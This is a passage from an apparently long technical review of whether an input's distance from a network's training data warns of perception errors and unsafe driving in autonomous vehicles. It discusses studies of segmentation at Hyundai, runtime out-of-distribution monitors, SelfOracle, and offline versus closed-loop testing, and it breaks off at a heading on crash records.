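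More recent work has not settled the question. *Themis* (2024), a paper on automatic testing of neural networks, describes the relation between surprise coverage and a network's decision logic as unclear. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues leaves open the similar question about structural coverage. Neither is a new correlation experiment, so the numerical evidence in this section dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns networks that were modest even for their time.

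### How far the results extend to a pedestrian detector

MNIST digits measure 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 pictures 32 by 32. A distant pedestrian may fill an area of that size in a road image, but the detector must also find the pedestrian among everything else in the scene. ImageNet photographs are closer to camera images in complexity, and Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship on them between surprise coverage and either adversarial images or errors. This makes the strong results on digits a poor guide to road data, although the finding covers only two networks and does not prove that the measure fails on all complex images.

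Classifiers give one answer per image, so a tester can mark it right or wrong. A detector may find four of five pedestrians in an image, place one box badly and report a person who isn't there. The tester has to choose rules for whether that image counts as one error, three errors or a success, and that choice could change the correlation between coverage and the number of errors found.

The experiments also treat every error as equally serious. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as much as mistaking a truck for an aeroplane, and neither has consequences on a road. Clustering removes repeated errors but does not measure how serious the remaining faults are. It would merge thirty consecutive misses of the same pedestrian into a single fault if the frames look alike, although whether the car can brake in time may depend on the number of consecutive misses.

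## Studies on whether road images far from the training data are perceived worse

In a 2020 study with Hyundai, Kim and colleagues directly tested whether a network performs worse on road images with higher surprise. Other researchers have measured something similar on public driving images while developing runtime monitors, which check inputs or outputs during driving and can reject them.

### Surprise and segmentation quality at Hyundai

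Hyundai's network assigned every pixel to one of 12 classes: the road surface, vehicles, three colours of lane line, five kinds of painted road marker, toll gate markings, and "void" for everything outside the road. There was no class for pedestrians. The images were video frames from fisheye cameras on a car driven in varied road conditions and at different times of day. Kim and colleagues tested the network on 2,186 of these frames.

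For each test image, they sampled 1,000 pixels from each class that the network predicted and averaged their surprise, which gave one value per class and image. They compared this value with the image's IoU for the same class, measured against hand-drawn labels. The IoU also covers the whole class, so all the vehicles in an image share one score.

The table gives the rank correlations. A value of −1 would mean that a more surprising image always had a lower IoU.

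| Class | Test images containing it | Likelihood-based surprise and IoU | Mahalanobis distance and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Lane lines | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

Kim and colleagues had expected a weak result for the void class, because it combines everything beside the road and has no consistent appearance. The correlations for the other classes are much stronger than those between surprise coverage and ordinary errors in image classifiers, but they concern the surprise of single images, not the coverage of a test set.

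The correlations also leave much unexplained. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. For Mahalanobis distance, that share is about half for the road surface and less than a third for vehicles.

Some of the relationship may reflect how busy a scene is. The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising showed mostly empty road. An empty road is common in the training data and easy to segment. The correlations don't show whether the network does worse on the more surprising of two equally busy scenes.

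The size of an object also affects its IoU. If the network draws a vehicle 100 pixels wide two pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 98/102, or 0.96. The same two-pixel error on a distant vehicle 10 pixels wide gives 8/12, or 0.67. If distant vehicles tend to have higher surprise, size alone would produce some negative correlation between surprise and IoU.

The two measures ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation above 0.98 in every class, but Mahalanobis distance was much faster to compute, at about 55,000 pixels a second compared with 249 for the likelihood-based form. At those speeds, a full image of 512 by 336 pixels would take about three seconds with Mahalanobis distance and more than eleven minutes with the likelihood-based form.

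### Leaving familiar images unlabelled

Kim and colleagues studied whether Hyundai could save money by labelling only the more surprising test images. They ranked the images by Mahalanobis distance, treated those with the lowest values as unlabelled, and assumed that the network had segmented them perfectly. Because they had labels for every image, they could check how wrong this assumption was.

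When they skipped half the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lane lines or road markers. When they skipped 40%, the skipped images had an average vehicle IoU of almost 0.9. Assuming an IoU of 1 for that 40% would overstate the average over the whole test set by about 0.04, which may be acceptable to an engineer comparing two versions of a network.

It is harder to accept in a safety case. Half of the 972 images with vehicles is 486, so a rate just under 5% could still mean that the network segmented the vehicles badly in 24 images. All 24 would have low surprise, so a tester who labels only surprising images would never find such errors, however much driving the company records. The tester can limit the problem by also labelling a random sample of the unsurprising images. If about 300 independent images from that group contained no failure, the tester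 could be 95% confident that the group's failure rate is below 1%.

Averaging over a class can also hide an error. Suppose a network does have a pedestrian class, and an image shows four nearby people covering 2,000 pixels each and a fifth, farther away, covering 50. If the network segments the first four perfectly and misses the fifth, the IoU is 8,000/8,050, or 0.99. The missed person doesn't affect the surprise value either, because the tester samples only pixels that the network labelled as pedestrian. The image therefore looks familiar and almost perfectly segmented, even though the missed person may be about to step into the road. The same can happen with a distant car in Hyundai's vehicle class.

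### Retraining on surprising images

Developers could also use surprise to choose which images to add to the training data. Kim and colleagues tested this with 70,532 images from a second recording campaign. They trained one network on 16,750 of these images and nine others on the same 16,750 plus extra images. For each of the nine, the extra images came from the most surprising 30% of the available images, from the least surprising 30%, or from all of them at random. They measured the IoU for vehicle bodies on 10,000 separate images.

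| Images added | From the most surprising 30% | From the least surprising 30% | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.4329 | 0.4305 | 0.4246 |
| 3,375 | 0.4253 | 0.4397 | 0.4269 |
| 5,025 | 0.4392 | 0.4359 | 0.4417 |

Without any added images, the IoU was 0.3831. Every addition raised it by at least 0.04, but the selection method made little difference. Surprising images gave the highest IoU in the smallest addition, unsurprising images in the middle one, and random images in the largest. The results for vehicle wheels followed the same pattern.

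Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when a developer can add only a few. In the smallest addition, surprising images gave an IoU 0.0083 higher than random images did, but the results are equally compatible with no advantage. Only one network was trained on each set, and doubling the number of surprising images from 1,675 to 3,375 lowered the IoU by 0.0076. More data should not normally lower the IoU, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

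All the added images contained more than 1,000 vehicle pixels. This excluded scenes whose only vehicle was small and distant, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether surprise helps to find training images of such scenes.

### How much a monitor depends on the network

A runtime monitor estimates how far each input is from the training data while the car is driving. It gives the input an anomaly score and rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold. In a 2022 preprint, Henriksson and colleagues compared three such monitors on four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

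The simplest monitor rejected images for which the network's highest class score was low. ODIN first rescaled the scores and slightly altered the image, because this tends to change the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. OpenMax estimated the chance that an image belonged to no known class from its distances to the training images, computed near the end of the network. The unfamiliar images were photographs from the Tiny ImageNet collection, pictures of house numbers, and random noise.

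ODIN separated house numbers from ordinary images with an AUC of 97.2% on one network and 83.5% on another, although the second network was slightly more accurate on its own test images. On a third network, the AUC for random noise was 5.5%. ODIN almost always ranked the noise as more familiar than real photographs, because the noise produced stronger activations than the training images.

Henriksson and colleagues also saved each network after every tenth pass through the training data and tested the monitors on each version. A monitor's AUC could differ by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on house numbers between versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This happened even with the simplest monitor, which has no settings to tune. A developer who updates a network therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the network's accuracy hasn't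 changed.

To reject 95% of the unfamiliar images, which came from Tiny ImageNet, the monitors also had to reject between 46% and 72% of the ordinary test images, depending on the network and the method. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because some classes occur in both collections and so some of the Tiny ImageNet photographs were not really unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar images were harder to detect when the images were more realistic. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), a thesis based on six papers, reports that the anomaly scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images became more similar as the images became more complex. One of the papers used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to tell foggy highway scenes from clear ones, but the scenes came from a simulator. Methods that worked on digits and small photographs often needed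 substantial tuning for driving images, and developers have to repeat this tuning for each new version of the network.

Another of the six papers studied partly hidden pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. When a monitor rejected a prediction from the main pedestrian detector, additional networks took over, which improved the results. The monitor worked on the class scores of the boxes the detector had drawn, so it could not help if the detector drew no box around a pedestrian.

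### Monitors on driving images from several countries

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) later tested a monitor on real driving images. They used three segmentation networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities. For every pixel, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's 19 class scores and the scores of correctly classified training pixels of the same class. The Hyundai study had instead used internal values from just before classification.

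The monitor then rejected pixels beyond a threshold. As the threshold became stricter, Henriksson and colleagues recorded the share of pixels kept and the remaining error, which is 1 − IoU for those pixels. They call this error "risk", but it includes neither exposure nor severity. Their example safety requirement was a remaining error of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels kept.

The next table gives the range over the three networks. None of them had trained on any of the last four collections.

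| Images | IoU without monitor | AUC of the distance | Pixels kept at 15% remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training images | 85–86% | 0.91–0.92 | 99–100% |
| Cityscapes, other German cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe (larger part) | 72–76% | 0.73–0.80 | 62–98% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
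| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

All three networks did worse on images from other collections, and much worse on most of them. Unfamiliar streets are only one possible reason. Some BDD100K cameras did not point straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so a network could lose points for an answer that would have been correct under the Cityscapes rules. Performance dropped least on KITTI-360, whose labelling rules build on those of Cityscapes.

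The AUC results are more troubling for the use of distance, because distance was least useful for finding errors on the images where the networks made the most errors. Henriksson and colleagues computed an AUC for each collection, including the training images, so it presumably measures how well distance separates correctly from wrongly classified pixels. Distance separated them well on Cityscapes but poorly on the American and Israeli images, where one network's AUC was 0.54, close to random guessing.

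The share of pixels that the monitor had to reject to lower the error varied just as much. On KITTI-360, the best network reached a remaining error of 15%, down from 24%, while keeping 98% of the pixels. The weakest network could keep only 62%. On the BDD100K images, even the best network had a remaining error of about 29% when the monitor rejected half of the pixels. On several collections, stricter rejection increased the error of one network because the monitor discarded correct pixels and kept wrong ones.

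The monitor would probably perform worse in a car than these figures suggest, because Henriksson and colleagues chose the range of thresholds separately for each image, using the lowest and highest distance in it. They say that this isn't feasible during driving and that it shows the monitor's best-case performance.

They also call a collection in-distribution if some threshold meets both parts of their example requirement. Under this definition, A2D2 and BDD100K are out-of-distribution because the networks perform poorly on them, so the label can't be evidence that unfamiliar images cause poor performance. To test that, researchers would first have to measure how far each collection is from the training data, then compare this distance with the IoU.

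### What rejecting a pixel achieves

A monitor that keeps 98% of the pixels may still discard every pedestrian. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so the discarded 2% is about 42,000 pixels. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high covers at most 4,000, so ten pedestrians would fit in the discarded part.

Rejecting predictions also improves the score without improving the car's perception. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for road and the monitor rejects those pixels, the error on the remaining pixels falls, but the car still hasn't detected the pedestrian. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and say that the vehicle should proceed with caution. Slowing down for every rejected region may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway.

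Some requirements cannot be met at any threshold. In an example from Henriksson's thesis, which tests one network on its own training images, the monitor had to reject 38% of the pixels to reduce the remaining error to 5%, and no threshold could reduce it to 2%. A developer who needed 2% would have to relax the requirement, improve the network or restrict the operational design domain.

The thesis also proposes a requirement for video. In 99% of one-second sequences of ten frames, the IoU may fall below 80% in at most two frames. Unlike an average over separate images, this limits how many poor frames can occur close together. Henriksson could not test the requirement because the images lacked labels at a high enough frame rate.

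### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor can be designed to reject inputs from outside the training distribution (novelty detection) or inputs that the network gets wrong (error detection). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that safety requires error detection, and that researchers have mostly used novelty detection as a substitute.

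They tested the substitute by simulating a perfect novelty detector. They mixed ordinary test images with foreign, altered or adversarial ones, so they knew exactly which images the detector should reject. They then counted how many of each network's errors the detector would catch, for 27 mixtures of small images and two networks per mixture.

The perfect detector should do best with images of unknown classes, because the network cannot classify any of them correctly. It still missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of those experiments, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. When altered or adversarial images replaced the unknown classes, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

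Both problems occur with brighter images. One of their networks classified 93.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. In a mix of 10,000 images of each kind, the network would make 630 errors on the ordinary images and 1,960 on the brighter ones. A perfect novelty detector would reject all the brighter images and accept all the ordinary ones. It would catch 76% of the errors, but it would miss the other 630 and reject 8,040 correct answers.

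This calculation overstates the share of errors the detector would catch on the road, where unusual images are probably much rarer. If only one image in a hundred were brighter, the same detector would catch just 3% of the errors. Nearly all the other errors would occur on ordinary images, which the detector accepts.

Novelty benchmarks can also lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on all the mixtures. The one that caught the largest share of errors rejects images whose activations fall outside the ranges seen in training. It did not have the same lead when they counted the novel images each monitor caught instead of the errors.

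### Why familiar images can still be hard

*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes two sources of uncertainty in a network's answer. One is inadequate training, for instance when the training data contain no images of a certain kind. Distance from the training data may well reveal this. The other is ambiguity in the input. The paper's example is a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4, where even a perfectly trained network can only guess.

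More training data would not resolve that ambiguity, but an input with more information, such as radar or a sharper camera image, might. A pedestrian may be so far away that she covers only a dozen pixels, or may show only a shoulder behind a parked van. The training data could contain hundreds of similar views, so the image's surprise could be low while the chance of a missed detection is high. Measuring the image's distance from the training data would therefore not help.

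Weiss and Tonella define uncertainty quantification as computing a number that rises with the likelihood or severity of a wrong output. A developer has to show by experiment that surprise rises in this way, and the correlations at Hyundai suggest that it does so only in part.

The clearest measured errors on familiar inputs are on training images. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. The original formula for distance-based surprise would give each of these images a score of zero, because the nearest training trace in its predicted class is the image's own. The Cityscapes networks had an IoU of only 85% to 86% on their own training images, though some of that error probably lies along the edges of objects, where it matters little for safety.

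Networks have also handled some unusual inputs well in tests. The network above classified four out of five of the brighter images correctly. The KITTI-360 images came from different cameras and had a much wider format than the Cityscapes images, yet the best network's IoU fell only from 81% to 76%. None of these figures separately measures performance on small, distant or partly hidden people, who barely affect an average over pixels.

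Distance can be slightly better at finding errors when the reference data excludes misclassified training images. Guérin and colleagues noticed that these images often lay far from the other images of their class in the network's internal representation. Excluding them from a monitor's reference data raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at 68%. The 2024 driving study also used only correctly classified pixels as its reference.

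### Other ways to detect errors

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) review the wider research on such monitors in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and conclude that the experimental results conflict too much to show which methods work. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, several methods that had done well in their original papers gave unsatisfactory results. For monitors that use a network's internal values, researchers still have no agreed rule for choosing which layer to take them from.

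The survey also distinguishes several ways an input can be unusual, which a single threshold on distance treats alike. A dog crossing the road is new to a network trained on the Cityscapes classes, which don't include dogs, so any answer the network gives will be wrong. A pedestrian in winter clothes is unusual for a detector trained in summer, but the detector may still detect the pedestrian. Fog and sensor faults may do little or great harm, depending on their severity.

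Some monitors look for errors without measuring distance from the training data. One compares the detections from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a sign that the detector may have missed an object. Another compares a segmented image with the shapes that a laser scanner measures. A third checks successive video frames for objects that keep appearing and disappearing. Comparing two cameras can reveal that the detector missed a pedestrian in one image, provided it found her in the other. A distance computed for each box cannot reveal the miss, because there is no box to compute it for.

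Even a perfect error detector would raise many alarms that don't matter for safety. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. They suggest using a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to identify these situations and building monitors for them.

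## Whole-drive tests and crash investigations on whether distance gives warning of unsafe driving

When a perception module misses an object, whether anyone gets hurt depends on where the object is and how the rest of the car responds. An image's distance from the training data might therefore predict perception errors but not collisions. Testing this requires studying whole drives, which researchers mostly do in simulators because crashes there harm nobody.

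### When a missed object becomes a hazard

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its perception module misses a parked car behind it for one minute and a pedestrian in its path for one second. At 30 images a second, that makes 1,800 missed detections of the parked car and 30 of the pedestrian. Missing the parked car doesn't matter as long as the vehicle keeps moving forward, but the vehicle travels 15 metres towards the pedestrian before it detects her.

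Whether those 15 metres matter depends on how much room is left. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², its stopping distance is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 7) = 23.6 metres

The detector makes the same error in each of the following cases, missing the pedestrian for one second. If she is 45 metres away when she comes into view, she is 30 metres away after the missed second, and the car stops about 6 metres short of her. If she first appears at 35 metres, only 20 metres remain, and the car hits her at about 25 km/h. At 10 m/s, the car would have stopped about 13 metres short of her even if she had first appeared at 35 metres.

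Other parts of the car can make up for a missed pedestrian. Tracking software may keep her last known position for a few frames, or a radar may detect her. But these parts can also make things worse. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision of Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took account of her. It then lost her for a few frames, planned a new path without her, and detected her again too late to stop. In another run, Apollo slowed down in time but then followed the pedestrian instead of letting her pass, and ended up in the wrong place. Through manual analysis, the researchers found that the cause was often a chain of failures.

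*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) proposes a model that combines perception errors (misses and false alarms) with the traffic situations a vehicle meets to estimate how often the whole vehicle fails. At the time, the paper described the relation between perception errors and collisions as insufficiently studied.

### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

A tester can also score perception errors by how much they change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a measure of this kind in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a planning network on recorded drives to predict where the car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. The tester runs this planner once with the true objects and once with the objects that the perception module reported, and then compares the two predictions:

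PKL = Σ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ), summed over future moments t

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i)), summed over positions i

pₜ is the probability of each position at moment t when the planner is given the true objects, and qₜ is the probability when it is given the reported ones. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical.

In a simplified example, the planner considers two possible positions at one future moment, before and beyond a crossing. Given the true objects, including a pedestrian on the crossing, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to stopping before the crossing. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this probability falls to 0.1, and the score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses only a parked car behind the vehicle, the plan probably stays the same and the score is about zero.

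The score doesn't measure harm, however. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the two predictions swap places and the score is again 1.76, although an unnecessary stop on an empty road is much less dangerous than hitting a pedestrian. The score also depends on the planner, so one that ignores pedestrians would give every missed pedestrian a score of zero. The measure can't serve as a runtime monitor because the tester needs to know the true objects.

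*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows that some sets of perception errors score well on common metrics but still cause the system to break driving rules. This is a further reason to look beyond ordinary detection scores. The researchers searched for such errors deliberately, so the result does not show how often they occur on the road.

Nobody appears to have tested surprise directly against a planner-based score. A developer with labelled drives could do this fairly easily by computing the surprise and the change in the plan for each image, then checking whether the most surprising images also have the largest changes. The errors at Hyundai correlated with surprise, but an error in the shape of a distant vehicle may leave the plan unchanged.

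### Small errors that build up

A test on recorded images also leaves out the effect of one error on the images that follow. If a steering network turns slightly too far left, a real car moves left and the next image shows the road from a new position. In a recording, the next image is the same whatever the network did. Engineers call a test on recorded images open-loop or offline. They call a test closed-loop or online if the network's output moves the car.

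Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared offline and online tests of three steering networks in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), which extended their first comparison, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They described driving scenarios by 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and speed, and generated 90 scenarios that together contained every feasible pair of attribute values. For the offline test, the simulator produced a sequence of images with the correct steering angles for each scenario. In the online test, each network steered the simulated car.

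A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. It passed the online test if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre. The researchers derived the 2.5-degree limit from the one-metre limit by estimating the steering error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

| Network | Unsafe drives (of 90) | Unsafe drives that passed the offline test | Share of offline passes with an unsafe drive |
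|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 75% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 76% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 80% |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In all but two of these cases, the network passed the offline test but drove unsafely. For Autumn, 84% of all drives were unsafe, compared with 75% of those that had passed the offline test, so a pass was only weak evidence of safe driving. A failure was much more informative, since 74 of the 76 cases in which a network failed the offline test also had an unsafe drive.

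In one of the scenarios, the steering error was below one degree in every image, but the small errors added up and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre. If a car moved one centimetre farther from the centre with each image, at 20 images a second, it would be a metre off after five seconds.

The percentages depend on the limits. A stricter limit on the steering error would make the offline test catch more of the unsafe drives, although Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit does not change their conclusions. The networks also drove poorly in these scenarios, which included rain, snow and fog. A better network might produce fewer disagreements because it would drive safely more often.

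Ul Haq and colleagues then tried to find conditions in which offline testing alone would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios in total, which took around 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for predicting when offline and closed-loop tests would agree applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with a certain kind of roadside, and it was right only 71% of the time. The rules also differed between the networks, so a developer couldn't use one network's results to decide which closed-loop tests to skip for another.

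These results show another problem with surprise coverage. A test set of recorded images has fixed coverage for a given network and settings, but in closed-loop driving the network helps to determine which images it receives. A network that lets the car drift towards the kerb receives images of the road from unusual angles, and these may fill intervals that a better network never reaches. Higher coverage during a drive could therefore indicate bad driving rather than thorough testing. But if images become more unusual as a car drifts out of its lane, their distance from the training data might give a warning in time.

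### Reconstruction error as an early warning

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this idea with SelfOracle, a tool that measures distance by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Three steering networks each drove three simulated tracks under ordinary conditions and under seven changed ones: a cycle of day and night, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. Each of the 72 simulations lasted two laps.

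SelfOracle learns what is normal from ordinary laps. It averages the reconstruction error over several successive images, so that a single odd frame does not set off an alarm. To choose the alarm threshold, it fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from ordinary driving:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution and ε the false-alarm rate that the developer is willing to accept. With ε = 0.05, about 5% of ordinary errors should exceed the threshold θ. The developer doesn't need any examples of crashes to set it.

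An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. Stocco and Calzana had to write their own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures how far an image lies from its nearest training images in the features of a separate network. The next table gives the results for ε = 0.05.

| Method | Crashes and departures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, ordinary conditions |
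|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The best autoencoder therefore gave warning of about three in four crashes and departures. This is much better evidence that distance gives warning of unsafe driving than the correlations between surprise coverage and errors in image classifiers, because it concerns what the car did. But the result depended heavily on the choice of distance measure. The convolutional autoencoder predicted almost none of the crashes and departures, because the threshold that suited ordinary driving was too high for it. It still ranked dangerous windows above safe ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.864.

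A false-alarm rate of 4.6% per three-second window means roughly one false alarm a minute in ordinary driving. In changed conditions, the best autoencoder raised 1,432 alarms, of which only 405 (28%) preceded a crash or departure. Many of the others correctly detected unusual weather or light, but the car still drove safely.

A stricter threshold, with ε = 0.01, reduced false alarms in ordinary driving to 0.2%, or about one every 25 minutes, but it also reduced the share of crashes and departures that were predicted to 56%. The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1%, which does not match the results for either threshold.

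The design of the simulations probably also helped SelfOracle. The rain, snow and fog grew gradually heavier and lighter over a minute, so the images became more unusual well before the car left the road. Predictions remained good even six seconds ahead, but Stocco and Calzana warn that this may be due to the gradual changes. The images would not change gradually if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van on a familiar street.

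The researchers applied SelfOracle to recorded images after the drives had ended. No alarm made the car brake, so the study doesn't show how many crashes the warnings would have prevented. It still addressed safety more directly than most work on monitors. Weiss and Tonella observed in 2022 that, with few exceptions, researchers evaluated such monitors by a model's predictions rather than by failures of the whole system.

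### Distance compared with other warning signs

Newer driving software often combines perception and planning in one large network that produces a path for the next few seconds. This gives a monitor more information to use, such as the planned path. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether a network's internal values give better warning of unsafe driving than its outputs.

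One of their networks, LaneSegNet, draws a map of the lanes around the car. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to its internal values on training images and scored each new image by its negative log-likelihood, much as in likelihood-based surprise. They then ranked 4,439 images by this score and by other signals to test how well each picked out badly drawn lanes, meaning lanes more than half a metre off on average.

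| Warning signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Distance, from features of all camera images | 0.636 |
| Distance, from features of the road area in the images | 0.679 |
| Distance, from the network's internal view from above | 0.729 |
| Classifier trained to predict errors from internal values | 0.780 |
| Classifier trained to predict errors from the drawn lanes | 0.825 |
| Classifier trained on both | 0.811 |

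Distance gives some warning here, but a classifier trained on past errors does better. It does best when it uses only the drawn lanes, without the network's internal values. Errors may be visible in the drawn lanes themselves, for instance when a lane changes width abruptly or is drawn twice. The classifier does slightly worse when it also uses the internal values, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

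Rejecting images by distance reduced the average error only slightly. The best of the three distance monitors rejected 15.9% of the images, and the average error in the rest was 0.47 metres, compared with 0.50 metres over all images. The test also leaves out an important kind of failure, because the error score covers only lanes that the network drew roughly in the right place, and Advani and colleagues excluded images in which the network found no lane at all.

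Advani and colleagues found the same pattern for VAD, a network that plans the car's path. A classifier using the network's internal values predicted planning errors with an AUC of 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. The error is partly defined by the planned path, which could favour the second classifier. They therefore repeated the comparison with failures that depend on information this classifier lacks, such as how close the car comes to other road users. Adding the internal values still did not clearly improve the predictions. These comparisons used recorded drives, so an error could not affect the images that followed.

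Testers can also look for danger by calculating where the car is heading. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compute the car's possible future positions in a simulator to find near misses, then vary the scenario around each one to search for failures. Their method exposed 38.09% more failures than an existing failure predictor and took less time. A near miss can occur among familiar objects, so this method may find dangers that distance from the training data would not reveal.

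Even within a single system, more unusual input does not always have more severe consequences. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo R1, a network that plans a path and explains it in a sentence. They altered 1,996 recorded clips in eight ways, including four levels of random noise. The strongest noise raised the planner's average error by at least 15% in lane keeping but not at stop signals. But when an alteration changed the planner's explanation, the path's deviation was in one of the two most severe groups in 11.8% of cases at stop signals and 2.9% in lane keeping.

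An alteration of the same strength may thus be tolerable on average in one scene, yet the failures that do occur there may be more severe. The difference in noise tolerance is uncertain, because the stop-signal result held in only 56% of the repeated samples that the researchers drew from their data. They measured how far the planned path moved but did not simulate collisions, and a sudden stop could move the path about as far as a swerve into oncoming traffic.

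### From a warning to a reaction

A warning reduces risk only if the car reacts to it in time. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested both the warning and the reaction. Their monitor uses a planner's internal values and the predicted paths of other road users to estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision. It was trained on collisions between planned paths and other road users, not on distance to the training data. When the estimated risk is high, the car brakes to a standstill.

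The monitor was tested in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that uses recordings of real streets to generate new camera views as the car moves. Each scenario puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the car's path. A car driven by a planner called UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs without the monitor and 23.7% with it.

The scenarios were all critical, which makes braking look better than it would in ordinary traffic. When Xiong and colleagues set the monitor to catch half of the collisions, 95.0% of its alarms were correct in the simulator, where about half of the samples led to a collision. On ordinary recorded drives with four planners, only 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct, and each false alarm would stop the car.

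UniAD's results also vary between studies. *LaWanle* (2026) cites collision rates of 89% for UniAD and 93% for VAD in tests with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles. Xiong and colleagues used a version of UniAD that adjusts its path to avoid collisions, which may explain their lower figure. Both planners had done well on recorded drives. *LaWanle* notes that the usual score on such drives rewards a model for simply continuing the car's current motion.

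A car can also fail to act on a correct warning. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors in two simulated encounters. In one, animals cross the road. A rule based on safe distances requests braking, but the planner scores its normal path higher and the car keeps going. Later braking does not prevent a collision. A monitor based on the planner's uncertainty raises no alarm. In the other encounter, the uncertainty monitor responds to a pedestrian in the lane, but the car intervenes only if the warning lasts for three successive updates. The warning ends sooner, and the car hits the pedestrian.

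Requiring several warnings in a row reduces false alarms, as SelfOracle's averaging does, but it delays the alarm. Two selected encounters can't show how often either problem occurs. The uncertainty in this example comes from the planner's scores, so a monitor based on distance might have responded differently.

A direct test of distance would need pairs of scenes that differ only in how familiar they are. *Fail2Drive* (2026) provides such pairs in the CARLA simulator, including some with objects that the driving models have not seen before. In tests of seven recent models, the researchers found widespread overfitting and unexpected failures. If someone also measured each scene's distance from a model's training data, the pairs could show whether collisions increase with distance.

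Even then, simulated results might not apply to real roads. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that in one simulator, the steering network Dave-2 sometimes moved into the left lane on short stretches of road before a left turn, but in the others it stayed in its lane. A developer who relied on a single simulator might have tried to repair a fault that never occurs on the road, or missed a real one.

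### What crash records show

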